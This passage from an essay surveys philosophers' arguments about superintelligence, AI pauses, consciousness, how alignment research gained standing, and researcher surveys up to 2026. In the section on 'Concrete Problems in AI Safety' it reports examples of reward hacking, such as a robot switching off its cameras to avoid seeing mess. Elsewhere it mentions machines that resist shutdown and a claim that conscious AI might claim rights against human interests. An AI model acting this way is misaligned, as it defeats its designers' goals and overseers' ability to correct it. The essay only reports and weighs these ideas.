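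Her objection resembles Searle's complaint that Kurzweil used "intelligent" in two senses. It is a good reason to choose words carefully, and perhaps to worry about employers who measure their staff by output. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on the word "superhuman", because he defines superintelligence by performance, and a machine that outperformed people at strategy and engineering would be just as hard to stop whatever it was called.

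### Statements from autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026, leaders of AI companies were themselves asking for development to slow down. Michael LaBossiere, a philosopher who has debated since the 1980s whether AI will kill everyone, suspected their motives. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (LaBossiere 2026), he suggests that frightening claims help established companies obtain regulations that they can afford to follow and newcomers cannot. He suggests that the claims also make the product sound powerful and distract people from immediate harms such as privacy violations, exploited workers and pollution.

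This repeats Floridi's charge of distraction and adds a motive. But a claim that works as marketing can also be true, and LaBossiere went on to consider what follows if this one is. He imagined a neighbour working on something at home that has a decent chance of blowing up the whole neighbourhood. The others should stop him, even if he is sincerely mistaken about the danger, as long as they can't tell that he is. He can't excuse himself by saying that somebody down the road would build it anyway, because they could stop that person too. So although LaBossiere distrusted the warnings, he came close to the conclusion of those who believe them. The exception is if the companies are lying, though he noted that what they say might still happen to be true.

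Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, also advised suspicion, saying that believing predictions uncritically "amounts to obeying in advance" (quoted in Weinberg 2026, *Mini-Heap*). Her remark applies well to a company's claim that superintelligence is inevitable, since people who believe this may not try to prevent it. Predictions of disaster fit the remark less well, because people usually make them to get others to prevent the disaster.

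Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, and the statistician William Fithian led a group that studied whether governments could pause AI development for at least a decade. The group assumed that world leaders would prefer a pause if they could be confident that others were pausing too, or that they would catch any cheating in time (Weinberg 2026, *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?*).

Their proposal depends on the difference between training a model and running one. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train powerful models and instead make chips that run approved models quickly but are practically useless for training new ones, even if somebody steals them. Governments would gradually retire most or all of the existing training chips. The group thought this was enforceable because only a few companies control crucial steps in making AI chips. A project using hundreds of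 thousands of chips for months is also much easier to find than one person training a small model on one computer, which nobody could detect.

The problem Cappelen and colleagues saw with a ban is that developers are in a race and each fears being the only one to stop. The report addresses half of this problem by offering leaders a way to check on each other, but it does not try to show that they want to pause. It also acknowledges that these checks might fail after an unforeseen breakthrough in methods. If somebody discovered how to train a powerful model with a thousandth of the usual computing power, a cheat would need far fewer chips and might go undetected.

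Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, said he had been sceptical of a pause. The month before, he had instead suggested keeping ways of living that do not depend on networks. Dennett had named dependence on the internet as the more serious threat in 2012, and some philosophers still had this worry. Being able to live without networks would be useful after an attack by people or machines, and one country can prepare for it without anybody else's agreement.

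### Old predictions and recent results

When Dreyfus refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire in 2012 or 2013, he spoke of the failure of all work in AI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This conjecture from 1859 specifies where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers are distributed. Claude and Alpoge wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic later used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

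Dreyfus, who died in 2017, might have pointed out that a mathematical proof is right or wrong whatever the situation. He was interested in skills that depend on the situation, like knowing when to return a gift. Paid freelance work tests that kind of skill better, because clients leave a great deal unsaid. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI systems real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best system did so in 2.5 per cent of cases. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new model had reached 41.3 per cent.

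AI still falls short on most of these projects, but an increase from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about a year is hard to call a failure. Language models also easily handle sentences like Lenat's about Mary and the dog in the window, which Dreyfus thought nobody could understand without feelings and a body. His followers can reply, perhaps correctly, that the models rely on the work of millions of writers who had both, but they then give up the prediction that a machine without a body couldn't handle such sentences.

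Floridi correctly bet that no program would win the Loebner gold medal by July 2018. Less than five years after that date, Dennett warned about machines that already passed for people online. Floridi's bet therefore showed good judgement about the date, but it is little evidence of the limits of computers.

Floridi's claim that nobody had any idea how to begin building true AI is harder to judge. If true AI means a system that can do research mathematics and a good deal of professional work, people were closer to knowing in 2015 than he thought, because the neural networks they later built it from already existed. If it means a system that understands what it is doing, Floridi can still say that nobody has begun. Under the second definition, what these systems can do doesn't refute his claim, but the claim also has no bearing on whether machines will outperform people.

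Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or by 2040. He could still prove right, though his remark looks much less safe than it did. The freelance index is stricter than his test in that the average human he had in mind could not do most of its projects to a professional standard, but more lenient in that it leaves out manual work. His main argument relied on emulating a brain, whereas engineers got most of their recent results by training networks on text, a form of machine learning. He had expected machine learning to be more useful for getting beyond the human level.

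These results affect some of the older arguments much more than others. They don't affect Searle's, because he had granted, for the sake of argument, that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted. His argument allows for any achievement by a computer, so no achievement can refute or support it. He would presumably have said that Claude manipulated symbols without knowing what a prime number is.

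Lucas and Penrose argued from sentences that a formal system cannot prove. Lean has checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the hypothesis is not such a sentence and its proof does not affect their logical argument. But Penrose also thought that mathematical insight requires physical processes that no computer can simulate. Most of the work of proving the hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, turned out not to need such processes. Alpoge contributed to the proof, though, so the example does not exclude human insight altogether.

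Block's conversation machine looks up replies that programmers have stored in advance. They could not have stored a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one. Block's point about the meaning of "intelligent" survives, but anyone who suspects that real language models are only a larger version of his machine now has to explain where the proof came from.

A machine's proof of a great theorem adds little support to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because it doesn't show what the machine would do with power. It also doesn't resolve Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion, because a high level of performance at one task doesn't show whether better machines will keep producing better machines.

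### The turn to consciousness

Much of what philosophers wrote about language models was about whether they could be conscious. Chalmers, for example, argued in 2023 for roughly 25 per cent confidence that there would be conscious AI within a decade, according to Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026). He gave even odds that engineers would build systems with the features that leading theories of consciousness require, such as senses and unified goals, and even odds that such systems would be conscious, then multiplied the two.

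Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins, gave what may be part of the explanation when he launched the annual series *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* in October 2026. Weinberg (2026), in *New*, reports that Lazar thought philosophers were less involved in discussions of AI than they should be, partly because the subject had often been on the margins of the discipline, apart from some work in logic and the philosophy of mind. Consciousness falls under the philosophy of mind, one of those exceptions. Journals had published on it for decades, supervisors could judge a thesis about it, and specialists had theories ready to apply to the new machines.

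Philosophers can also ask whether today's chatbots are conscious without predicting what engineers will build, whereas work on superintelligence is always open to the objection that it may never exist. The question of consciousness also occurs naturally to anyone who has spent an evening talking to a chatbot.

What AI systems say about themselves does not help to answer whether they are conscious. A mathematician who works in AI pointed out, in a comment on the blog Leiter Reports, that companies train their systems to deny being conscious and could just as easily train them to insist that they are conscious and demand equal rights. He expected that somebody would soon have to decide what to do when an AI says it wants to join a trade union, though he doubted that any present system was conscious.

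Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, thinks that companies will make thousands or millions of machines whose consciousness is disputed before anyone can settle whether they are conscious. He lists ten features that a reasonable theorist might consider essential to consciousness. One is that the subject can know about its own experiences, another that experiences are available for planning, speech and memory, and another that a subject's experiences at any moment form a single whole. If the first of these is essential, a machine that does not represent itself in any way cannot be conscious; otherwise, it might be. Schwitzgebel argues that people cannot learn which features are essential through introspection or by thinking about the concept of consciousness, and that science will not settle the question soon either.

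He supports this by showing how widely the experts disagree. In 2017, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and two colleagues argued that self-driving cars could be conscious after a few straightforward changes. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems already are conscious. Block, Searle, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith and the neuroscientist Anil Seth considered conscious AI a distant prospect at best. Such disagreement makes it unlikely that the answer is obvious, but it does not prove that the question is unanswerable, since one side may be right.

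Seth's view is a form of biological naturalism, a name Searle had used for his own position. Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. Brains constantly predict and adjust the condition of the body, such as its temperature and blood chemistry, and he thinks feelings come from this regulation. A language model has no body to regulate. Block similarly suspects that consciousness may depend on how neurons work as well as on what they compute. A functionalist will reply that if the biological details matter, they matter because of what they do, and that engineers could in principle build something else that does the same thing.

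If Seth and Block are right, a superintelligence made of ordinary chips would feel nothing, but it could still exist and be dangerous. Whether a machine is conscious still matters when people have to decide how to control it. Schwitzgebel writes that richly conscious AI systems would deserve rights, including the right to shape their own development, perhaps even against human interests. One of the four survival stories that Cappelen and colleagues describe depends on people switching off dangerous machines. Switching off a conscious machine might amount to killing it, so a government that was unsure whether a machine was conscious might hesitate. The delay would help a machine with bad goals whether or not it felt anything.

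### Kaufman's complaint

In August 2026 the philosopher Dan Kaufman attacked many of his colleagues in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, a post on Leiter Reports. He wrote that functionalism had been "a dead letter" until philosophers, excited about AI, forgot why. According to Kaufman, they were now saying that AI thinks and may even be conscious, and some were worrying about their obligations to machines when people had not yet worked out how to meet their obligations to victims of famine and war.

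Several readers replied that functionalism had never died. One listed work by functionalists from the 1970s to the 2010s, and another pointed out that it was the most popular theory of consciousness in the PhilPapers Survey. Philosophers answered that survey in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so functionalism was already popular before the excitement about language models, though the excitement may have won it new supporters. A third reader traced the name back to William James and Ernst Mach, whose functionalism was about how an organism deals with its surroundings, and said that later philosophers had used the word for something quite different.

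A reader who had written an undergraduate essay on AI in the late 1980s complained that enthusiasts never seemed to know the work of Dreyfus and Searle, and that nobody had answered either of them. The complaint is fair in Searle's case, in the sense that philosophers still disagree about his argument, but some of Dreyfus's claims about what machines could do have turned out to be wrong.

Most of Kaufman's post was instead about the use of AI to do philosophy, which had become a practical problem by then. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg 2026) reported that AI-generated submissions had flooded some philosophy journals and that peer-reviewed journals had published articles written by AI. Defenders of using AI to do philosophy often asked whether anybody would care how a cure for cancer was found if it worked. Kaufman answered that philosophy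 does not produce cures, since philosophers have disagreed about every significant subject for millennia and supposedly refuted theories keep coming back. He thought that philosophy is closer to literature, where it matters whose voice one is reading, and that it depends on conversation with other people.

One reader called this a selection effect. Philosophers once argued over whether matter is made of atoms and whether the universe had a beginning. When people made progress on these questions, they stopped calling them philosophy, so the questions left in philosophy are bound to look hopeless. Galen Strawson, a philosopher of mind, liked the post but did not consider philosophy's ability to revive dead debates a virtue.

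A.B. Jimenez-Cordero suggested, as a compromise, that even if philosophers never learn which theory of mind is true, they do learn which arguments fail and why. Much of their work is trying objections to a claim until one succeeds, then adjusting the claim and starting again. This is largely a search through combinations, so he expected AI to become very good at it, possibly better than any human, as it had in mathematics. He left open whether AI would then be doing philosophy as a whole or only the part that people now do in journals.

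The disagreement bears on Bostrom's proposal that philosophers postpone the eternal questions and leave them to a well-designed superintelligence. The proposal makes sense if philosophy is a search for answers, since a more capable searcher could find them. On Kaufman's view, philosophers do something for themselves and each other that a machine could not do for them, however many arguments it produced, just as someone with better social skills could not take over their friendships.

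## 2014 to 2026: effects on the standing of alignment research

In February 2016 Bostrom spoke in Phoenix at one of the main AI conferences, to an audience of mostly computer scientists. Conitzer, one of the computer scientists there, wrote in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Bostrom was more controversial than any other speaker in recent memory. Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave him credibility he did not deserve. Others asked people to keep an open mind, but Conitzer saw nobody endorse Bostrom's ideas, and assumed that most people shrugged and went back to work.

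Ten years later, leading AI companies employed alignment researchers, some of them philosophers. There are at least three possible explanations for the cool reception and what followed. Perhaps well-known philosophers such as Searle and Dreyfus delayed the subject by making it look foolish. Perhaps machine-learning researchers distrusted it because it came from philosophy, and would have done so whatever philosophers said. Or perhaps philosophers' opinions hardly mattered, and alignment research became respectable because senior computer scientists publicly supported it, technical papers gave researchers problems to work on, and donors funded it.

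### Why AI researchers kept away

Conitzer begins his own explanation with the history of AI. Early researchers promised a great deal, but their programs worked on toy examples and failed on real problems. The field lost its reputation and much of its funding, recovered, and then lost them again. Researchers learned to avoid anything that looked like hype, and many people in machine learning even stopped calling their work AI.

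The panel after Bostrom's talk showed this caution. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, got a laugh by saying the talk was "blissfully devoid of any data", though he conceded that this was in the nature of the problem. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the association behind the conference, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test for one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi said it was as if people had responded to the discovery of the structure of DNA by talking only about how somebody might abuse it. Conitzer thought this was an excellent point but added that there must also be risks nobody had noticed yet.

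AI researchers also thought that important pieces were missing. A new success in a game did not alarm them, because programmers had beaten the world chess champion with methods that were of little use for anything else. Conitzer thought it humanly impossible to predict AI accurately to the end of the century, which was further in the future than Turing's 1936 paper on the foundations of computer science was in the past.

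None of these objections comes from Searle or Dreyfus. Conitzer describes the Chinese room only as a puzzle that some AI professors enjoy in the first lecture before moving on to writing programs that play Connect Four. He notes in a single bracketed sentence that philosophers do not necessarily accept Bostrom's premise. He was explaining his colleagues' reluctance, and would probably have said more about philosophers' dismissals if they had been holding the subject back. Dreyfus may have had an indirect influence, because he had attacked AI's early promises, but AI researchers could see for themselves that their programs had failed.

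Alignment research gained standing while its best-known philosophical critics were still dismissing it. Searle's hostile review of *Superintelligence* appeared in October 2014. Within a few months Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial, and by 2016 a top machine-learning conference had held a workshop on AI safety. Dennett did not sign a statement about the risk of extinction from AI until 2023.

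Philosophers might have caused a delay less directly, by discouraging younger colleagues from working on the subject in the 1990s. This is plausible but hard to test. However, Good published his 1965 paper in *Advances in Computers*, where AI researchers could easily have found it, and they mostly ignored it too. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the idea that machine-learning researchers looked down on philosophy, since in that case they had no more reason to listen to Searle than to Bostrom.

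### A computer scientist with the same message

There is some evidence that the label "philosophy" hurt the standing of alignment research. A researcher who was entering machine learning around that time recalled in 2026 that people often dismissed Bostrom's book as "philosophy", as if that proved it worthless. Vael Gates, who interviewed about 100 AI experts in 2022, found that machine-learning researchers prefer to read work by other machine-learning researchers, which tends to be more technical and less philosophical.

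Stuart Russell said much the same as Bostrom, but he was a computer scientist who had co-written the standard AI textbook. He spoke about the danger at an international AI conference in 2013, the year before Bostrom's book came out, and in April 2014 he published an article on it with Stephen Hawking and the physicist Max Tegmark. If the subject's philosophical origin had been the main obstacle to its acceptance, Russell's support should have done much to overcome it.

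Russell seems to have had limited success at first. The researcher who recalled the reception of Bostrom's book also remembers colleagues dismissing Russell as a believer in old-fashioned AI, the kind that came before machine learning took over. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about the danger to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose methods were then transforming the field, all played it down. One person's memories may not be representative, especially since this person was on the unpopular side, but they suggest that researchers who did not want to hear the warning could find a reason to reject it even from a computer scientist. The warning's origin in philosophy was probably a handicap, but not the largest one.

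### A robot that stops looking for dirt

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other machine-learning researchers published in 2016, used a cleaning robot as one of its main examples. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer, or switch off its own cameras if its designers reward it for seeing no mess. The paper said that researchers could discuss such accidents without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and that those scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation.

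Bostrom's pleasure-seeking machine of 1997 had a similar fault. The robot version was more useful to a doctoral student, who could build a small simulated world, train a program in it, measure how often the program cheated, and publish the result. It also partly answered Dietterich's request for experiments, although an experiment on a cheating robot gives no evidence about whether there will be an intelligence explosion.

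Afterwards, the open mockery mostly gave way to politeness. The same researcher remembers telling strangers at conferences about trying to stop AI from killing everyone. The strangers would say that was cool, then describe their own work on computer vision.

Musk's money also helped, though not all of it went to work on superintelligence. Conitzer won one of the grants with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, to study how AI could make ethical decisions, such as what a self-driving car should do when a crash is unavoidable. He chose the topic partly because he thought immediate progress was possible there, and he wrote that AI researchers still did not know how to do anything useful about superintelligence. Money could also cause resentment. During the Phoenix conference, somebody at another scientific meeting proposed spending 10 per cent of the AI research budget on AI's effects on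 society, and Conitzer doubted that researchers short of funds would welcome the people raising such concerns.

The explanation that credits papers, senior scientists and money fits these events best, but it needs some correction. The sceptical philosophers' verdicts seem to have had little effect. Bostrom's had a considerable effect, because his book reached donors and public figures even when it failed to impress the researchers. Musk recommended it the year before the grants. Some of the technical problems were also older philosophical problems about superintelligence, restated without mentioning it.

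The explanation also leaves out progress in AI. Conitzer points out that most researchers had dismissed deep learning, the approach behind today's systems, until the few who persisted with it got impressive results. Alignment research may have gained standing in a similar way once anyone could see language models behaving in ways their developers had not intended. Hinton and Bengio both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, after ChatGPT's release. The funding, the papers and the better AI systems arrived within a decade of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the field's standing.

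*Timeline of AI safety* dates the subject's "mainstreaming" to 2013 to 2022 and says that it separated from transhumanism in the same period. MIRI, for example, gave up its old name and sold the "Singularity" brand. The title of Burden et al. (2023), *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, implies that the change was complete. Martin Rees, who co-edited the book containing their chapter, had helped to found the Cambridge centre intended to make such subjects respectable, so a less involved historian might have been more cautious.

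### What AI researchers told surveys

Surveys show how AI researchers now regard the danger, which is related to the standing of alignment research but distinct from it, since someone can believe in the danger and think the papers about it are poor.

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, founded by Katja Grace, a former doctoral student in philosophy. She has led four of them since 2016, according to the organisation's *FAQ*. The 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents, and Scientific American noted that the headlines about it all reported some version of a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. In the 2024 survey, more than half of 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate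 Plot* that 72 per cent also wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority, which is the closest of these figures to a measure of alignment research's standing.

Another survey from the same year seems to contradict this. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the answers into about fifty categories. Only 3.4 per cent mentioned existential risk, while 10.6 per cent mentioned malicious use, the most common worry. O'Donovan and colleagues call the result a corrective to the safety field's interest in long-term, speculative risks.

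The two surveys are compatible, since a researcher who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction at some point may still worry most about fake news at the next election. The ranking of concerns also depends on how answers were categorised. "Alignment and control" (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0) were all counted separately from existential risk. One respondent in the safety category wrote that human-level AI "is approaching but we are not ready". Adding these four categories to existential risk gives 12 per cent at most, since one answer could count in several categories. Existential risk would still not come first, because combining malicious use with ordinary misuse would give about 20 per cent.

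Both survey teams had views of their own. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for focusing on existential risk and for treating researchers as if they could forecast the future, though Grace and her co-authors themselves warn that experts in AI are not experts in forecasting it. Jack Stilgoe, who co-wrote the survey about worries, had complained in *Science* in 2024 that talk of AI safety was leaving little attention for other concerns.

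Field (2025) ran a much smaller survey of what AI experts know about safety research, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies. Of those who replied, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate them. About 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and the people who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned.

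These are the average answers to four of Field's statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI and beyond is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
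| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The differences look large, but Field's survey included only ten safety researchers. Their averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven answered these questions. Most came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety that Field lists as an affiliation.

Field suggests that people who want to communicate about AI safety should start by explaining its basic concepts. That would help if ignorance makes people complacent. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and anyone who joins a safety fellowship will hear the worries and learn the vocabulary together. Similarly, people who know many astrological terms are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, but that isn't a reason to teach the terms.

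Neither Field's survey nor the one about worries can show why alignment research gained or lacked standing. Neither included questions about whether respondents had read any philosophers, or whether a philosopher's name on an argument made them trust it less. Field came closer to an experiment by randomly giving each person one of four texts, one by Russell and the others by a software engineer, a former OpenAI employee and a journalist. A real test would require giving everyone the same argument and telling half of them that a philosopher wrote it.

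### AI ethics against AI safety

Researchers who study AI's dangers also disagree about which dangers deserve attention. "AI ethics" usually means work on harms from present systems, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and loss of privacy. "AI safety" usually means work on keeping much more powerful systems under control, and includes most alignment research. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert, took leave from his university in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He had assumed the two terms meant nearly the same thing until he found that the two communities despised each other.

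The complaint is mostly the one Floridi and Dennett made in 2015, that talk of superintelligence distracts people from present harms. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) expected to find each side accusing the other of drawing attention away from it, but found that the accusations came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. By his own account, he belongs mostly to the safety side.

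He answers that total attention may not be fixed. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a year about the dangers of AI, half about ethics and half about extinction. If articles about extinction rise to 70 and the total stays the same, articles about ethics fall to 30. But if fear of extinction makes editors more interested in AI generally, and they print 200 articles, 70 of them about ethics, then ethics gets 20 more articles than before, even though its share falls from 50% to 35%.

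Häggström cites two attempts to test whether concern about extinction distracts from AI ethics. The first found that measures of attention and funding for AI ethics rose substantially over the rest of 2023 after two open letters that spring had put extinction in the news, though OpenAI's release of GPT-4 the same spring could explain much of the rise. The second was an experiment in which people first exposed to worries about AI safety gave more support to work on ethical problems. This evidence is only preliminary, but it points against the critics who complain of distraction, and they had offered no evidence of their own.

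Häggström also thinks that the dispute depends on whether the existential risk is real. Meredith Whittaker, a leading critic of the technology industry, has called it a ghost story, and if she is right, the money should go elsewhere. Häggström says that AI ethicists rarely argue that the risk is unreal, and argue badly when they do, so he looks for psychological reasons for their view. He suggests, for example, that scholars who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups find it hard to make sense of a danger that would kill everybody alike. He admits that this is speculative. It also describes the sceptical philosophers poorly. Thorstad, for example, gave five reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion, which readers can assess without knowing his politics.

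Philosophers helped make the quarrel more bitter. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued in 2024 that AI safety grew out of a bundle of movements including transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they connected with eugenics and racism. They are right about much of the history, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky both came to the subject through the Extropians' mailing list, but an argument's origin does not determine whether it is sound. Häggström also accuses the pair of quoting Hinton unfairly. Hinton had said that being replaced by smarter machines was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, and they left out the end of the sentence, where he said that bias and discrimination needed urgent attention.

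Longtermism caused a more avoidable problem. Safety researchers often justified their work by the enormous number of people who might live in the future if humanity survives. Häggström made this argument himself and still thinks it is valid, but he now advises against using it in public because it makes the danger sound remote and asks people to accept a disputed moral theory. People who think AI may kill everyone within years can say that instead.

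*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) suggests ending the division by defining safety research as all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. Universities and funders would then judge each project on its merits. This would end a pointless argument about labels, but funders with limited money would still have to choose between studies of biased hiring software and studies of machines that resist being switched off.

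### "If and then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann had made a more careful version of the distraction charge years earlier. His argument grew out of a talk at a 2006 Oxford forum on life extension and human enhancement. The forum's host was an institute named after James Martin, who also paid for the start of Bostrom's institute.

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objects to arguments that begin with an "if" about a barely possible technology and move to a "then" about a consequence that demands attention now. By the end, listeners have forgotten the "if". For example, if people could ever conquer ageing, withholding the treatment might indeed be as bad as murder. But some enthusiasts go on to suggest that anyone who doubts today's research on ageing is an accomplice to murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. Nordmann thinks that ethical concern is scarce and that people should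 not waste it on incredible futures.

His main targets were nanotechnology and human enhancement, and he mentioned machines that might be held responsible for crimes only as a passing example. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply his criticism to existential risk from AI. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support, and that few of the papers considered the companies, infrastructure and politics that any future AI would depend on. They left out books, including *Superintelligence*, and their search for phrases such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI" would have missed technical papers that avoid such language, such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

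Nordmann accepts some conditional claims about the future, such as the claim that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues. Unlike the examples he criticizes, this claim leads people to ask whether the warming will continue and whether they can stop it, which are questions about the present. Chalmers's argument is more like the Netherlands claim, because he gives reasons for expecting human-level AI and lists what might prevent an intelligence explosion. The argument of Cappelen and colleagues is too, because they ask how likely each way of avoiding disaster is.

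Nordmann's criticism works better against a speaker who describes what a superintelligence would do with a bad goal and then demands action without saying how likely anyone is to build one. Even then, the speaker might be able to show that it is likely enough to justify acting. By 2026, superintelligence was also a much less remote prospect than immortality had been in 2007.

### Philosophers on the payroll

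AI companies now hire philosophers, partly to help with alignment. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2026 that it was a great time for philosophers and that the company had "just hired a whole bunch of them" (University of York, *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI*, 2026). NPR covered the trend in a radio interview (Mohammad, Detrow and Yu, *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models*, 2026).

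Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) lists Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, and Iason Gabriel and four others at Google DeepMind. Levinstein's career shows how the standing of alignment research has changed. He helped turn MIRI's decision theory into work a philosophy journal would publish, and he now works for one of the companies whose systems MIRI worried about. In July 2026 Harvey Lederman, on leave from the University of Texas, announced that he was joining Anthropic "to work on alignment and character", where character means roughly the values and manner the company wants its model to have.

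Other philosophers do occasional contract work. Samuel Elgin told Daily Nous that he gives a program a moral dilemma, asks what people ought to do and why, challenges the weak points in its answer, and then writes a report for the company on how well it reasoned. He is not involved in the programming. Douglas Lenat's company, which built Cyc, had earlier hired philosophers as "ontological engineers" to write common sense in formal logic. Tim O'Keefe, a specialist in ancient philosophy who spent a year there, recalled that the company mostly cared whether he could handle the logic.

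The new jobs do not make philosophy a qualification for alignment research in general. A doctoral student in AI ethics complained in the same discussion that most positions at AI companies required hands-on programming. This fits the view that the field's standing depends on technical work. Philosophers had once hoped to make the subject more respectable, but by 2026 they were gaining some respectability from it.

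Critics suspect that AI companies want philosophers' reputations more than their advice. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports accusations of "ethics-washing", which means using ethicists to make a business look responsible. Sam Altman has claimed that OpenAI employed hundreds of moral philosophers when it designed ChatGPT's rules, but this does little to calm such suspicions because it doesn't show whether anyone took their advice. A better test would be whether a philosopher has ever stopped or delayed a product, but outsiders can seldom find that out.

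Another worry is that financial interests could distort philosophers' judgment. When Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, he wrote that he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value, but admitted that some risk of distorted incentives remained. A reader asked why someone whose job might include judging a model's safety would accept shares at all. A university philosopher who receives a foundation's grant has a similar conflict of interest, but does not usually profit from the sales of a dangerous product.

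Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had paid philosophers to study the subject, fears that some philosophical ideas have too much influence inside AI companies. Utilitarians hold that people should do whatever produces the most well-being, and many of them think a machine's well-being would count as much as a person's. In September 2026, Hendrycks (2026) warned in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it.

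A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose an employee thinks that a universe of happy machines would contain a thousand times as much well-being as a human future, and that a superintelligence launched today would have a 1 per cent chance of creating it and a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone and creating nothing of value. If the human future is worth 1, launching has an expected value of 10. A utilitarian who trusted these numbers would launch, despite the 99 per cent chance of killing everyone.

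It is unclear how many employees think like this. On an effective altruism forum, the opening post of *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* called the article well informed and said effective altruists needed an answer ready. Some readers replied that a utilitarian might doubt that machines can be happy, or expect them to suffer. Another pointed out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would not try to make anybody happy, machines included, so a utilitarian has as much reason as anyone to want alignment solved first. In the example, if ten years of research raised the chance of success from 1 to 50 per cent, waiting would be worth about 500, fifty times as much as launching now, so the employee should wait unless a competitor is about to launch.
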